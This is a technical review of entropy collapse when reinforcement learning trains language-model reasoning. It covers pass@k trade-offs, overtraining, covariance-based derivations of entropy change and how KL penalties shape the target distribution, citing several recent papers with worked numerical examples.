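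| Mathematics, pass@64 | 68.4% | 71.3% | 73.8% |
| Code and instructions, average accuracy | 13.2% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| Code and instructions, pass@64 | 55.3% | 52.5% | 51.1% |

Preventing the collapse barely improved average accuracy on mathematics. The model with higher entropy did better on four of the five math benchmarks but 7 points worse on AMC 2023. Outside mathematics it did worse, and nearly all of the difference came from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, where it scored 6.3% and the collapsed model scored 12.4%. Collapse was not necessary for the gains in this experiment, though it did not obviously reduce them.

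Jin and colleagues also computed rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy on each benchmark. A value of −1 means that lower entropy always goes with a higher score, and +1 means that it always goes with a lower one. Only LiveCodeBench had a strongly negative correlation (−0.89), which every benchmark should show if accuracy always came at the expense of entropy. The others ranged from −0.15 on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, to +0.63 on IFEval, the instruction-following test. Two were almost zero, and the 2024 AIME's was +0.42.

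Entropy correlated positively with pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, on all five mathematics benchmarks, with coefficients between 0.13 and 0.59. Its correlation with average accuracy was less consistent.

### Overconfidence

Low entropy means high confidence, which is useful only if the model is more confident when it is right. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities. After GRPO, both had higher probabilities and the gap between them was smaller. The model's own probabilities would therefore be a less useful guide to which of its answers to trust.

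To check whether entropy collapse was involved in the overconfidence, Jin and colleagues trained more models with a fixed entropy term. A coefficient of −0.001 pushed entropy down further, and coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 pushed it up. Overconfidence and collapse were both worst with the negative coefficient, milder under plain GRPO, and milder again with each positive one. This is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, although they claim only a potential correlation. They trained on mathematics alone, so the result may not carry over to other subjects.

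### Can a collapsed model solve fewer problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on pass@k. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as k grew, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR gives a model no new reasoning ability and only makes it more likely to use solutions the base model could already produce.

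The crossover follows from how pass@k treats rare successes. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises p from 50% to 90% on one problem and cuts it from 1% to 0.1% on another. Pass@1 rises by 40 points on the first problem and falls by 0.9 points on the second. With 256 attempts, the model was already almost certain to solve the first problem before training, so the gain there disappears, but pass@256 on the second falls from 92% to 23%. Training can therefore improve pass@1 and lower pass@256, because the changes in the two scores come mainly from different problems.

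Collapse makes such losses likely. A solution that a model finds once in 100 attempts probably depends on one or more unlikely tokens, and those tokens lose probability when the distribution narrows.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw the same crossover in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained the model on about 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight responses to each problem on every pass through the data. They then sampled 256 responses to each test problem.

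| Attempts | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, GRPO | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The base model took the lead after a handful of attempts on MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, and after about 16 on the AIME. The AIME has only 30 problems, and the gap at 256 attempts is two of them. The drop on MATH-500 is a little over three percentage points, or about 16 problems.

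Jin and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO lowered pass@64 on three of five mathematics benchmarks. The average still rose from 68.4% to 71.3%, almost entirely because the score on the 2025 AIME rose from 33% to 57%. Increasing the number of updates per batch from one to four cut average pass@64 on mathematics from 74.4% to 71.3%, while average accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

There is also a mechanistic argument for Yue and colleagues' conclusion. New ability would have to appear on problems that the model never solves in training, but *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems supply no successful response to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites a contrast that supports this view. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's responses, does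 raise pass@k, presumably because it shows the model solutions it would not have found alone.

The argument holds only in practice, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability and no response is strictly impossible. Training on one problem can also make the model more likely to solve another.

### Training past the point of benefit

Chen and colleagues agree that pass@256 falls, but they argue that the model does learn to solve new problems during RLVR. In their view, it then loses more than it gained because training continues on problems it has already mastered.

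If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row at that rate is (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Pass@256 is therefore already almost exactly 1, and raising the success rate to 8/8 can barely improve it. Further updates can still concentrate probability on the solutions that the model samples most. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. Problems that the model solved seven or eight times out of eight made up 16% of the training signal at the start and 64% at the end.

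A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts may have a true success rate well below 1/8 on it. Even at a true rate of 1%, it would succeed at least once in eight attempts about 8% of the time. Chen and colleagues account for this with a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the eight results. Under this estimate, the expected benefit to pass@256 from more training is about 33 times as large for a problem that the model failed every time as for one that it solved once.

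The damage shows up most clearly late in training. These are the averages for OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, two harder benchmarks, over 20 epochs (full passes through the training problems):

| | Base model | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 26.5% | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 | 79.7% | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points but raised pass@1 by about 11. The next fifteen lowered pass@256 by another 4.6 points and raised pass@1 by only 0.4. The model's success rate on its training problems kept rising over those fifteen epochs, from 69% to 77%, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have seen steady progress.

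To find out whether the model had learned to solve new problems, Chen and colleagues took the problems that the base model failed on all 256 attempts and retested them after every epoch. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Some of these changes are due to chance. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so it can appear to become solvable or unsolvable without any change in the model.

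Their second test, which changed the training, is more convincing. They trained separate models, each only on problems that the current policy had solved a given number of times out of eight: zero, one, four or eight. Training only on unsolved problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on both hard benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes could lower it, and the decline grew with the success rate.

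In this setup, a model can learn even from problems it always fails. Every response to such a problem gets a reward of −1, so the updates lower the probability of the model's usual wrong answers and shift that probability to alternatives. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from these problems because their advantages are all zero. The DAPO developers and Cui and colleagues deliberately filtered them out, along with problems that the model always solved. If Chen and colleagues are right, this common practice discards the problems with the most potential to extend what the model can solve.

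They turned the idea into a training method called Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by its estimated remaining benefit and skips those with almost none. It also cuts the weight of positive rewards to 0.3. Of the four methods they compared, it was the only one whose pass@256 did not fall below the base model's on any of the four benchmarks. Its pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's on three of them and rose by 10 points, or three problems, on the fourth, the 2025 AIME. The method therefore looks better at preventing losses than at producing gains. It also loses some reliability, with a pass@1 on OlympiadBench of 37.1% compared with GRPO's 39.6%.

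Stopping early is simpler. In runs with the same reduced positive reward but no weighting by problem, stopping after five epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9% to 79.4%, close to the base model's 80.9%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

Some of the early rise in pass@1 may have little to do with reasoning. When Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxed expressions matched the right answer, the base model's score rose on every benchmark. The base model had evidently been finding some answers but presenting them badly, so RLVR's quick gains come partly from teaching it the expected format. This may also help explain why accuracy rises as entropy falls early in training, since settling on one answer format would raise the score and lower the entropy.

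### When reinforcement learning reaches new problems

Chen and colleagues' experiments used one set of training problems and models of about 7 billion parameters, and the result may depend on both. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 at two sizes. On the 2024 AIME, the pass@k curves of the 7-billion-parameter models crossed, as in Yue and colleagues' results. At 32 billion parameters, the trained model stayed ahead at every k tested, possibly because a stronger base model finds more good solutions during training.

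The same paper warns that pass@k is sensitive to the sampling settings, which could matter a great deal for models with low entropy. Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p set to 0.95. When a model is choosing between two tokens, those settings remove the less likely one if the other has a probability above about 0.85 at temperature 1. A collapsed model has many more such positions than its base model, so the settings remove more of its remaining variety. A higher temperature might recover some of the lost pass@256. Testing this would require comparing each model at its own best settings.

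The result also depends on the task. In a controlled setting, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only on tasks that pretraining had covered thinly, and only when the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, whereas the researchers who reported large gains used synthetic tasks that base models had rarely been trained on.

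The choice of training problems may therefore matter as much as the algorithm. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a model can't learn from rewards on its hardest problems without some outside structure, which a curriculum (a planned progression of training problems) can provide. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a similar emerging consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens the model's choice among solutions it already has on problems where the base model succeeds, and may produce new solutions on problems near the limit of its ability.

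## Why does reinforcement learning lower entropy?

Reinforcement learning lowers entropy mainly because its updates tend to move probability from unlikely tokens to tokens that were already likely. The training objective includes only reward, so it has no term that counteracts this shift.

### An objective that ignores variety

For a single prompt, training maximises the expected reward

J = Σ p(y) R(y)

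where the sum runs over all possible responses y, p(y) is the policy's probability of writing y, and R(y) is the reward for it. If one response has the highest reward, J is largest when the policy always gives that response, since any probability spent on another one lowers the average. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, call it trivial that a deterministic policy is optimal, and argue that variety matters only on the way there, for finding good responses.

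With verifiable rewards, many responses usually tie for the best score, because every correct answer earns the same reward. A policy that always solves a problem by one method has the same expected reward as one that picks among eight correct methods. The objective favors neither policy, so whether training keeps all eight methods or narrows to one depends on how the updates move probability.

### How one update changes entropy

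Take one position in a text, where token i has logit zᵢ and probability pᵢ. Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount Δzᵢ. Under the softmax function, a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (Δzᵢ − m), where m = Σₖ pₖ Δzₖ

Differentiating the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ Δpᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ Δpᵢ

The last sum is zero, because probabilities always add up to one and whatever some tokens gain, others lose. Substituting the first line into what remains gives

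ΔH ≈ −Σ pᵢ (Δzᵢ − m) ln pᵢ = −Cov(ln p, Δz)

The covariance is the average of ln p times Δz, minus the product of their averages, with each token weighted by its probability. When the tokens that the policy already favours get the larger logit increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues prove this result by adapting a 2025 derivation by Liu.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.802 nats, and the most likely token earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. In natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly it would change the policy's probabilities, each logit changes by the step size times the token's advantage. The advantage is the reward minus its average, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a covariance, so the reward can replace the advantage when calculating the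 covariance between ln p and the logit change. The average of ln p times the reward is 0.7 × (−0.357) = −0.250, and the product of their averages is −0.802 × 0.7 = −0.561. The covariance is the difference, about 0.31, so for small steps entropy falls by about 0.31 nats per unit of step size.

| Only token rewarded | ln p | Entropy change per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.7 | −0.357 | −0.312 |
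| Probability 0.2 | −1.609 | +0.162 |
| Probability 0.1 | −2.303 | +0.150 |

The calculation can use rewards in place of advantages because subtracting the average reward shifts every logit change by the same amount, which doesn't affect the covariance. For the same reason, rewarding all the tokens equally changes nothing, so the three entries add up to zero.

Rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises entropy if it is below. This threshold is one divided by the effective number of options, so it is 0.45 in the example, which has 2.23 effective options. The formula is a first-order approximation, but a good one for small steps. At a step size of 0.1, it predicts that rewarding the common token lowers entropy by 0.0312 nats, and the exact decrease is 0.0315.

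Rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy only at first. If training keeps rewarding the rarest token in the example, entropy peaks at 0.99 nats when that token's probability reaches about 37%. After that, the token is above the dividing line, and every further reward lowers entropy, eventually to zero. So when training reinforces a rare but better option, the policy's entropy rises, then falls as the policy settles on that option.

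### Why the covariance is usually positive

Hao and colleagues sort tokens into four cases, depending on how likely the token was and whether its response scored above or below the average for the prompt.

| | Response scored above average | Response scored below average |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

All four cases occur in every batch, so entropy collapses only if the two that lower it keep outweighing the two that raise it. This happens when the policy already gives higher probability to tokens that lead to success. For example, a model pretrained on a lot of mathematics tends to give higher probability to steps that lead to right answers, so training tends to reinforce tokens that were already likely.

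Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, saw this directly while training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The model consistently gave higher probability to responses with positive advantages than to those with negative ones, and the updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it, even though GRPO's advantages average zero within each group. This fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that incorrect responses have higher token entropy than correct ones.

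Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage was higher on prompts the model solved more often. It was lower on hard prompts because the tokens the model favoured were not reliably the good ones.

Petrenko and colleagues also use this idea to explain earlier work in which models improved with almost no real feedback, for example when the reward was agreement with the model's own majority answer, or even random. In their view, training merely sharpened a model that was already well calibrated. This explanation fits the majority vote but is harder to apply to random rewards, because the covariance is zero on average when the reward is unrelated to the response, and the formula then predicts no fall in entropy. Something else, perhaps the bias that clipping adds, would have to explain the sharpening under random rewards.

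To test the covariance formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without clipping or reusing batches. They treated each whole response as a single action, computed the covariance within each prompt's group of responses, and averaged over the batch. The covariance and the fall in entropy at each step followed very similar curves, large at the start and smaller later. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The abstract says the two "matched exactly", but the body's wording, "highly similar", is safer because the evidence is a resemblance between the curves.

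The match between the covariance estimate and the actual entropy change largely disappears at the level of single tokens. Hao and colleagues compared the two during GRPO training of three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found correlations between roughly 0 and 0.05. They attribute this to the estimate's assumption that all queries in a batch have the same entropy. Their own formula keeps the dividing line at e^(−H) but also accounts for clipping and each position's own entropy. It reached correlations of 0.39 to 0.42 and rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72.

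Hao and colleagues also stress that their formula has a much smaller average error than the covariance estimate. This is less impressive than the correlations, because entropy changes at single tokens are tiny and always guessing zero would presumably give a small error too. The covariance seems to explain well why average entropy falls, but it does not seem to identify reliably which tokens are responsible.

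### How equally good answers drift apart

Natural policy gradient is too expensive for most language-model training. Under plain policy gradient, Cui and colleagues show, a token's logit changes by

Δz = step size × probability × advantage

so the likelier of two equally good tokens gets the larger boost. This is how training can choose between answers that the objective rates the same.

Suppose two tokens lead to correct answers and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while a third, with probability 0.1, leads to a wrong one. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct tokens have an advantage of 0.1. Per unit of step size, the policy gradient raises the first token's logit by 0.06 and the second's by only 0.03. If training continues in small steps until the wrong token's probability falls to 0.01, the correct tokens end up at about 0.79 and 0.20. The odds between them have gone from two to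 one to about four to one, although both earn the same reward. Under natural policy gradient, both logits would rise equally and the odds would stay at two to one.

The drift slows as the wrong token becomes rarer, because the advantages of the correct tokens shrink towards zero. In this example it never quite stops, because some small chance of error always remains. Li and colleagues describe the same process as a feedback loop in which a policy that becomes slightly more confident in a few correct solutions samples them more often, which raises their probability again. Practical training uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's update separately, so neither of these simple cases describes it exactly.

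### Positive advantages and the fall

The tokens in successful responses appear to cause most of the collapse. Jin and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B in one run on only the tokens with zero or positive advantage, and in another on only those with zero or negative advantage. Entropy was 0.37 nats before training.

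| Tokens used in training | Entropy, nats | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Advantage zero or positive | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Advantage zero or negative | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

In experiments by Jin and colleagues, learning only from successes reduced entropy slightly more than ordinary GRPO did, while learning only from failures more than doubled entropy. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in the same comparison. Jin and colleagues' two runs reached almost the same average accuracy in mathematics, so a model can learn a great deal from its mistakes alone without losing entropy. However, the model trained only on failures did less well elsewhere. It scored 3.6% on LiveCodeBench, the same as before training and far below ordinary GRPO.

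Jin and colleagues explain the result using the gradient. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, its logit rises in proportion to 1 − p and the logits of all the other tokens fall. Likely tokens are sampled most, so they receive most of the increases. A negative advantage reverses these changes, moving probability from the tokens that the policy samples most to the rest.

This can't be the whole explanation. As the three-token example showed, rewarding every token equally changes nothing on average, because the frequent small boosts to the common token cancel the rarer, larger boosts to the others. With pass-or-fail rewards, ignoring the failures is equivalent, on average, to adding a constant to each prompt's advantages and rescaling them. So, averaged over all possible samples, learning only from successes should push the policy in the same direction on each prompt as learning only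 from failures.

The sixtyfold difference in entropy between the two runs must come from something this averaging leaves out. One possible cause is that each batch holds only a few responses to each prompt and GRPO updates on them several times. Repeatedly raising the probability of the sampled tokens pulls the policy towards those few responses, while repeatedly lowering it pushes probability out to everything the policy did not sample. If this is right, the difference should shrink in runs with very many responses per prompt and one update per batch.

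### Reused batches and narrow data

Entropy falls further when training reuses each batch more often, partly because the advantages become stale. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts. With rewards of +1 and −1, GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of 1. If the first update raises the success rate to 80%, a correct response in a fresh batch would have an advantage of only 0.5. Later updates on the old batch still use 1, so they reinforce correct responses twice as strongly as the policy's current success rate justifies.

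More updates per batch don't always lower entropy, however. Jin and colleagues tested settings with a higher upper limit on the probability ratio, under which entropy rose during training. More updates per batch made it rise faster, so reusing a batch amplifies whatever change is already under way.

Petrenko and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO, a simpler algorithm that scores each response against the average of the other responses to the same prompt. In their setup, GRPO used each batch twice, while RLOO made a single update per batch. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by operating simulated apps. They also trained the 8-billion model on competition mathematics. Entropy fell by nearly 90% with GRPO and by considerably less with RLOO.

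The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing samples, because RLOO also has no clipping and doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. Even with only fresh samples, RLOO can lose a lot of entropy when the base model's confidence already matches the reward well, because a positive covariance between the two lowers entropy.

Training data also affects entropy. Jin and colleagues trained models on subsets of the DAPO problems, chosen either at random or by a clustering method that picks similar problems. Entropy fell further with smaller subsets. At every subset size except 5,031 problems, models trained on similar problems ended with lower entropy than models trained on random ones. Smaller subsets are both less varied and more repetitive, so the comparison at equal size is better evidence that variety matters. A model trained on 616 similar problems still scored about as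 well as one trained on the full set of roughly 17,000.

### A minority of tokens carries most of the change

Most positions in a text have almost no entropy to lose. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at one position and 0.999 and 0.001 at another, then by the formula above, the same small increase in the likelier token's logit lowers entropy about 26 times as much at the first position. The increase would also be far larger at the first position, because a sampled token's logit moves in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.3 there and 0.001 at the second.

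Wang and colleagues observed this concentration in a Qwen3-14B model trained with the DAPO system. They grouped positions by their entropy before training and measured the average change in each group. Entropy barely changed at positions where it started low, and it rose more at positions where it started higher. DAPO uses a higher upper limit on the probability ratio, which works against collapse. Because entropy rose in this experiment, the result is only indirect evidence that a collapse would take place at the same positions.

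The same positions also matter most for learning. Wang and colleagues repeated the training but updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 45.6% to 56.7% and the 14-billion model's by almost 5 points. The 8-billion model scored about the same. Training the 8-billion model only on the other 80% of tokens hurt its accuracy badly and gave much lower entropy.

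Cui and colleagues found an even smaller group of tokens with an outsized effect. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, they scored each token by multiplying two differences, how far its log-probability was above the batch average and how far its advantage was above the batch average.

| Tokens, ranked by covariance score | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
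| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All | 0.003 |

The average over all tokens is tiny because the lower half, which averages about −0.146, almost cancels the upper half. The net push towards lower entropy is thus the small difference between large opposing pushes. The top 0.2% of tokens add about 0.006 to the average, twice its overall value, so without them it would be negative.

The most extreme scores in Cui and colleagues' analysis can't come from likely tokens with high advantages, which they describe as the danger. A log-probability can't be above zero, so at the entropies typical of these models it can exceed the batch average by only a fraction of a nat. With eight responses per prompt, the advantage can't be more than about 2.6. A score of 3 or 5 therefore has to come from a very unlikely token in a response that failed. Training lowers entropy by suppressing these rare alternatives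 as well as by boosting common tokens in successful responses. The suppression is probably a real part of the collapse, because Cui and colleagues' methods changed the whole entropy curve by restricting updates on no more than about one token in 500.

### What holds without the tabular assumption

The derivation above treats every logit as a separate parameter, as if the model kept a table with one row for each possible text so far (a tabular softmax policy). In a real language model, all the logits come from the same weights, so an update that raises one token's probability after one text also changes token probabilities after other texts. Jin and colleagues found that training only on mathematics also lowered entropy on prompts from other domains, though less than on mathematical ones. In a tabular policy, this training would leave entropy on the other prompts unchanged.

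Two papers from 2026 do without the assumption. Petrenko and colleagues derive a formula for policy gradient in general:

ΔH ≈ −α E[ A(a) L(a′) u(a)·u(a′) ]

Here α is the step size, and a and a′ are two tokens drawn independently from the policy at the same position. A(a) is the advantage of the first token, and L(a′) is how far the second token's log-probability is above average. The vector u is the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, and u(a)·u(a′) measures how much an update that favours a also raises the log-probability of a′. Entropy falls when rewarding some tokens tends to raise the probability of tokens that were already likely, even if the rewarded tokens were not. If updating one token did not affect the others, the formula would reduce to a correlation between advantage and log-probability, weighted by each token's probability.

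The formula covers only a single position and a small step, and it doesn't describe how rewards on one prompt change entropy on another. It also doesn't guarantee that entropy falls, which depends on the base model and the reward.

Li and colleagues prove a simpler statement, assuming only that the learning rate is small. When training raises the probability of a sampled token, other tokens lose probability. Entropy falls if the sampled token's log-probability is higher than the average log-probability of the other tokens, weighted by how much each one's probability changes. When training lowers the sampled token's probability, entropy rises under the same condition.

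In the earlier example, boosting the token with probability 0.1 takes probability from tokens whose weighted average probability is about 0.53. Entropy rises because 0.1 is below that average. Boosting the token with probability 0.7 lowers entropy because the other tokens' average is only about 0.16.

They proved a matching result for whole responses. They also checked the condition in Qwen3-4B-Base under three algorithms, one that learned mainly from successes, one mainly from failures, and one from both equally. In all three, the average log-probability of the sampled responses was well above the threshold, so in practice a positive advantage usually lowers entropy and a negative one usually raises it.

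The theorem's threshold depends on how the update redistributes probability, so nobody can compute it before making the update. The proof also doesn't cover clipping or the reuse of old batches, which ordinary GRPO relies on.

Some of the measured collapse may also come from rounding. Petrenko and colleagues note that common training software rounds the model's outputs to 16 bits before computing probability ratios. They prove that this raises the ratios on average, which favours falling entropy once clipping applies. When they trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld with DAPO, entropy collapsed. After they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, entropy rose quickly under the same algorithm. They suggest that such numerical errors may have caused some of the collapses in earlier papers. However, DAPO's clipping favours rising entropy, so their test does not show that better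 arithmetic would remove the collapse under plain GRPO.

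## Does a penalty for leaving the original model prevent collapse?

A strong penalty for moving away from the reference model can preserve variety, but it also limits accuracy. The weaker penalties common in practice often fail to prevent collapse, and many developers of reasoning models use none. Researchers disagree about why the penalty fails. Some blame the objective, because even the policy that maximizes it may be narrow. Others think that policy is varied enough but training doesn't reach it.

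### The best policy under the penalty

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / p₀(y) )

Here p is the policy and p₀ is the reference model. A policy that always writes one response to which the reference model gives a 1% probability has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Training then maximises

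J = Σ p(y) R(y) − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

where β is the price, in reward, of each nat. The policy with the highest J is

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives R(y) = β (ln p*(y) − ln p₀(y) + ln Z), and substituting this into J leaves

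J = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means moving the policy towards p*, which researchers call the target distribution.

Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 1%, and that response's reward is one point higher than every other response's. At β = 1, its target probability is 0.01e / (0.01e + 0.99), or about 2.7%. This rises to 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. A response whose reward is mistakenly high gains probability in the same way.

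The penalty includes an entropy bonus, because −KL(p ‖ p₀) equals the policy's entropy over whole responses plus the average of ln p₀(y) over the policy's responses. The second term rewards responses that are likely under the reference model.

### A Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty keeps a language model from collapsing. They stress that without it, neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent collapse, because reward alone does not favor variety.

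"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that the optimum under the penalty has the form of Bayes' rule: the original model is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence, and the target distribution is the posterior, where R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Reward maximisation without the penalty degenerates, while a method that matches a target distribution without maximising reward gets results comparable to the penalised version. The paper concludes that matching a distribution accounts for the success of reinforcement learning with the penalty.

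The Bayesian reading doesn't settle how strongly the reward should count as evidence. In the example above, a one-point advantage multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A small β makes the reward such strong evidence that the prior can't preserve much variety. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing settings like β.

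*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a policy trained with the penalty "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", because the target gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does. The target does have this property, but it offers little protection. At β = 0.01, all the other responses in the example have a combined probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴², so they would never be sampled in practice.

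### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper later accepted at the ICLR conference, ask what the policy would look like if training worked perfectly. Z cancels when one response's target probability is divided by another's:

p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = [ p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂) ] × exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β )

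If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, the target makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely. Making it only twice as likely would take a β of about 0.14. But at that β, a response that scores one point lower than another is only about 1,000 times less likely. β therefore controls both how strongly training suppresses bad responses and how much variety it allows among good ones.

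This matters most for RLHF, because a reward model rarely gives two good responses exactly the same score. These differences in score may help explain why a stronger KL penalty didn't restore the diversity of summaries in Kirk and colleagues' experiments.

In RLVR, all correct answers usually get the same reward, so the exponential equals 1 and the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model. For example, if the reference model solves a problem by algebra 45% of the time, with a diagram 5% of the time, and is wrong otherwise, the odds between the two methods stay at 9 to 1.

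| | Algebra | Diagram | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Target, β = 1 | 65.8% | 7.3% | 26.9% |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 79.3% | 8.8% | 11.9% |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.005% |

In every row, the common method is 9 times as likely as the rarer one. Lowering β removes errors but does not change that ratio.

"Designed to mode collapse" is too strong a description of this case. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target varied only if every high-reward response has a high probability, so a 9-to-1 split counts against it. But the reference model already had that split, and the target raises the diagram's probability from 5% to 10%. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the target becomes the filtered model, his term for the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the odds between its correct ones unchanged. Of all policies that are always right,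 this one is closest to the reference model. Whether this is collapse depends on whether the aim is to keep the reference model's variety or to increase it.

In their simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They tried several values of β between 0.001 and 0.03. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model gave more often.

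The formula doesn't fully explain this result. It predicts that 1 and 2 keep their original odds, so a run should end with only one answer only if the starting model almost never gave the other. It also rules out runs that settle on 2, but the paper says that "most" runs settled on 1, which suggests that a few settled on 2. Something in the training process probably added to the collapse.

### Missing a varied target

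The penalty for dropping a rare kind of answer is very small. Suppose a policy's target is 90% algebra and 10% diagrams. If the policy stops using diagrams, its divergence from the target is only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. This lowers its reward by about 0.01 at β = 0.1 and by about 0.0001 at β = 0.001. At β = 0.1, the policy therefore scores higher without diagrams if dropping them makes it 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

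A policy with unlimited flexibility would not have to trade variety for accuracy. Dymetman argues that real models do, because it is easy to memorize one correct response but hard to spread probability over all the correct ones in the right proportions. He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered model, whose entropy is about 2.0 nats.

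| β | Entropy, nats | Where the probability went |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% on one sequence, the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 97% on three sequences |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% on one sequence |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% on one sequence |

The same small model could have come much closer to the filtered model. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match. The collapsed policy's distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, while the best policy Dymetman found by searching directly for closeness had a distance of about 0.37.

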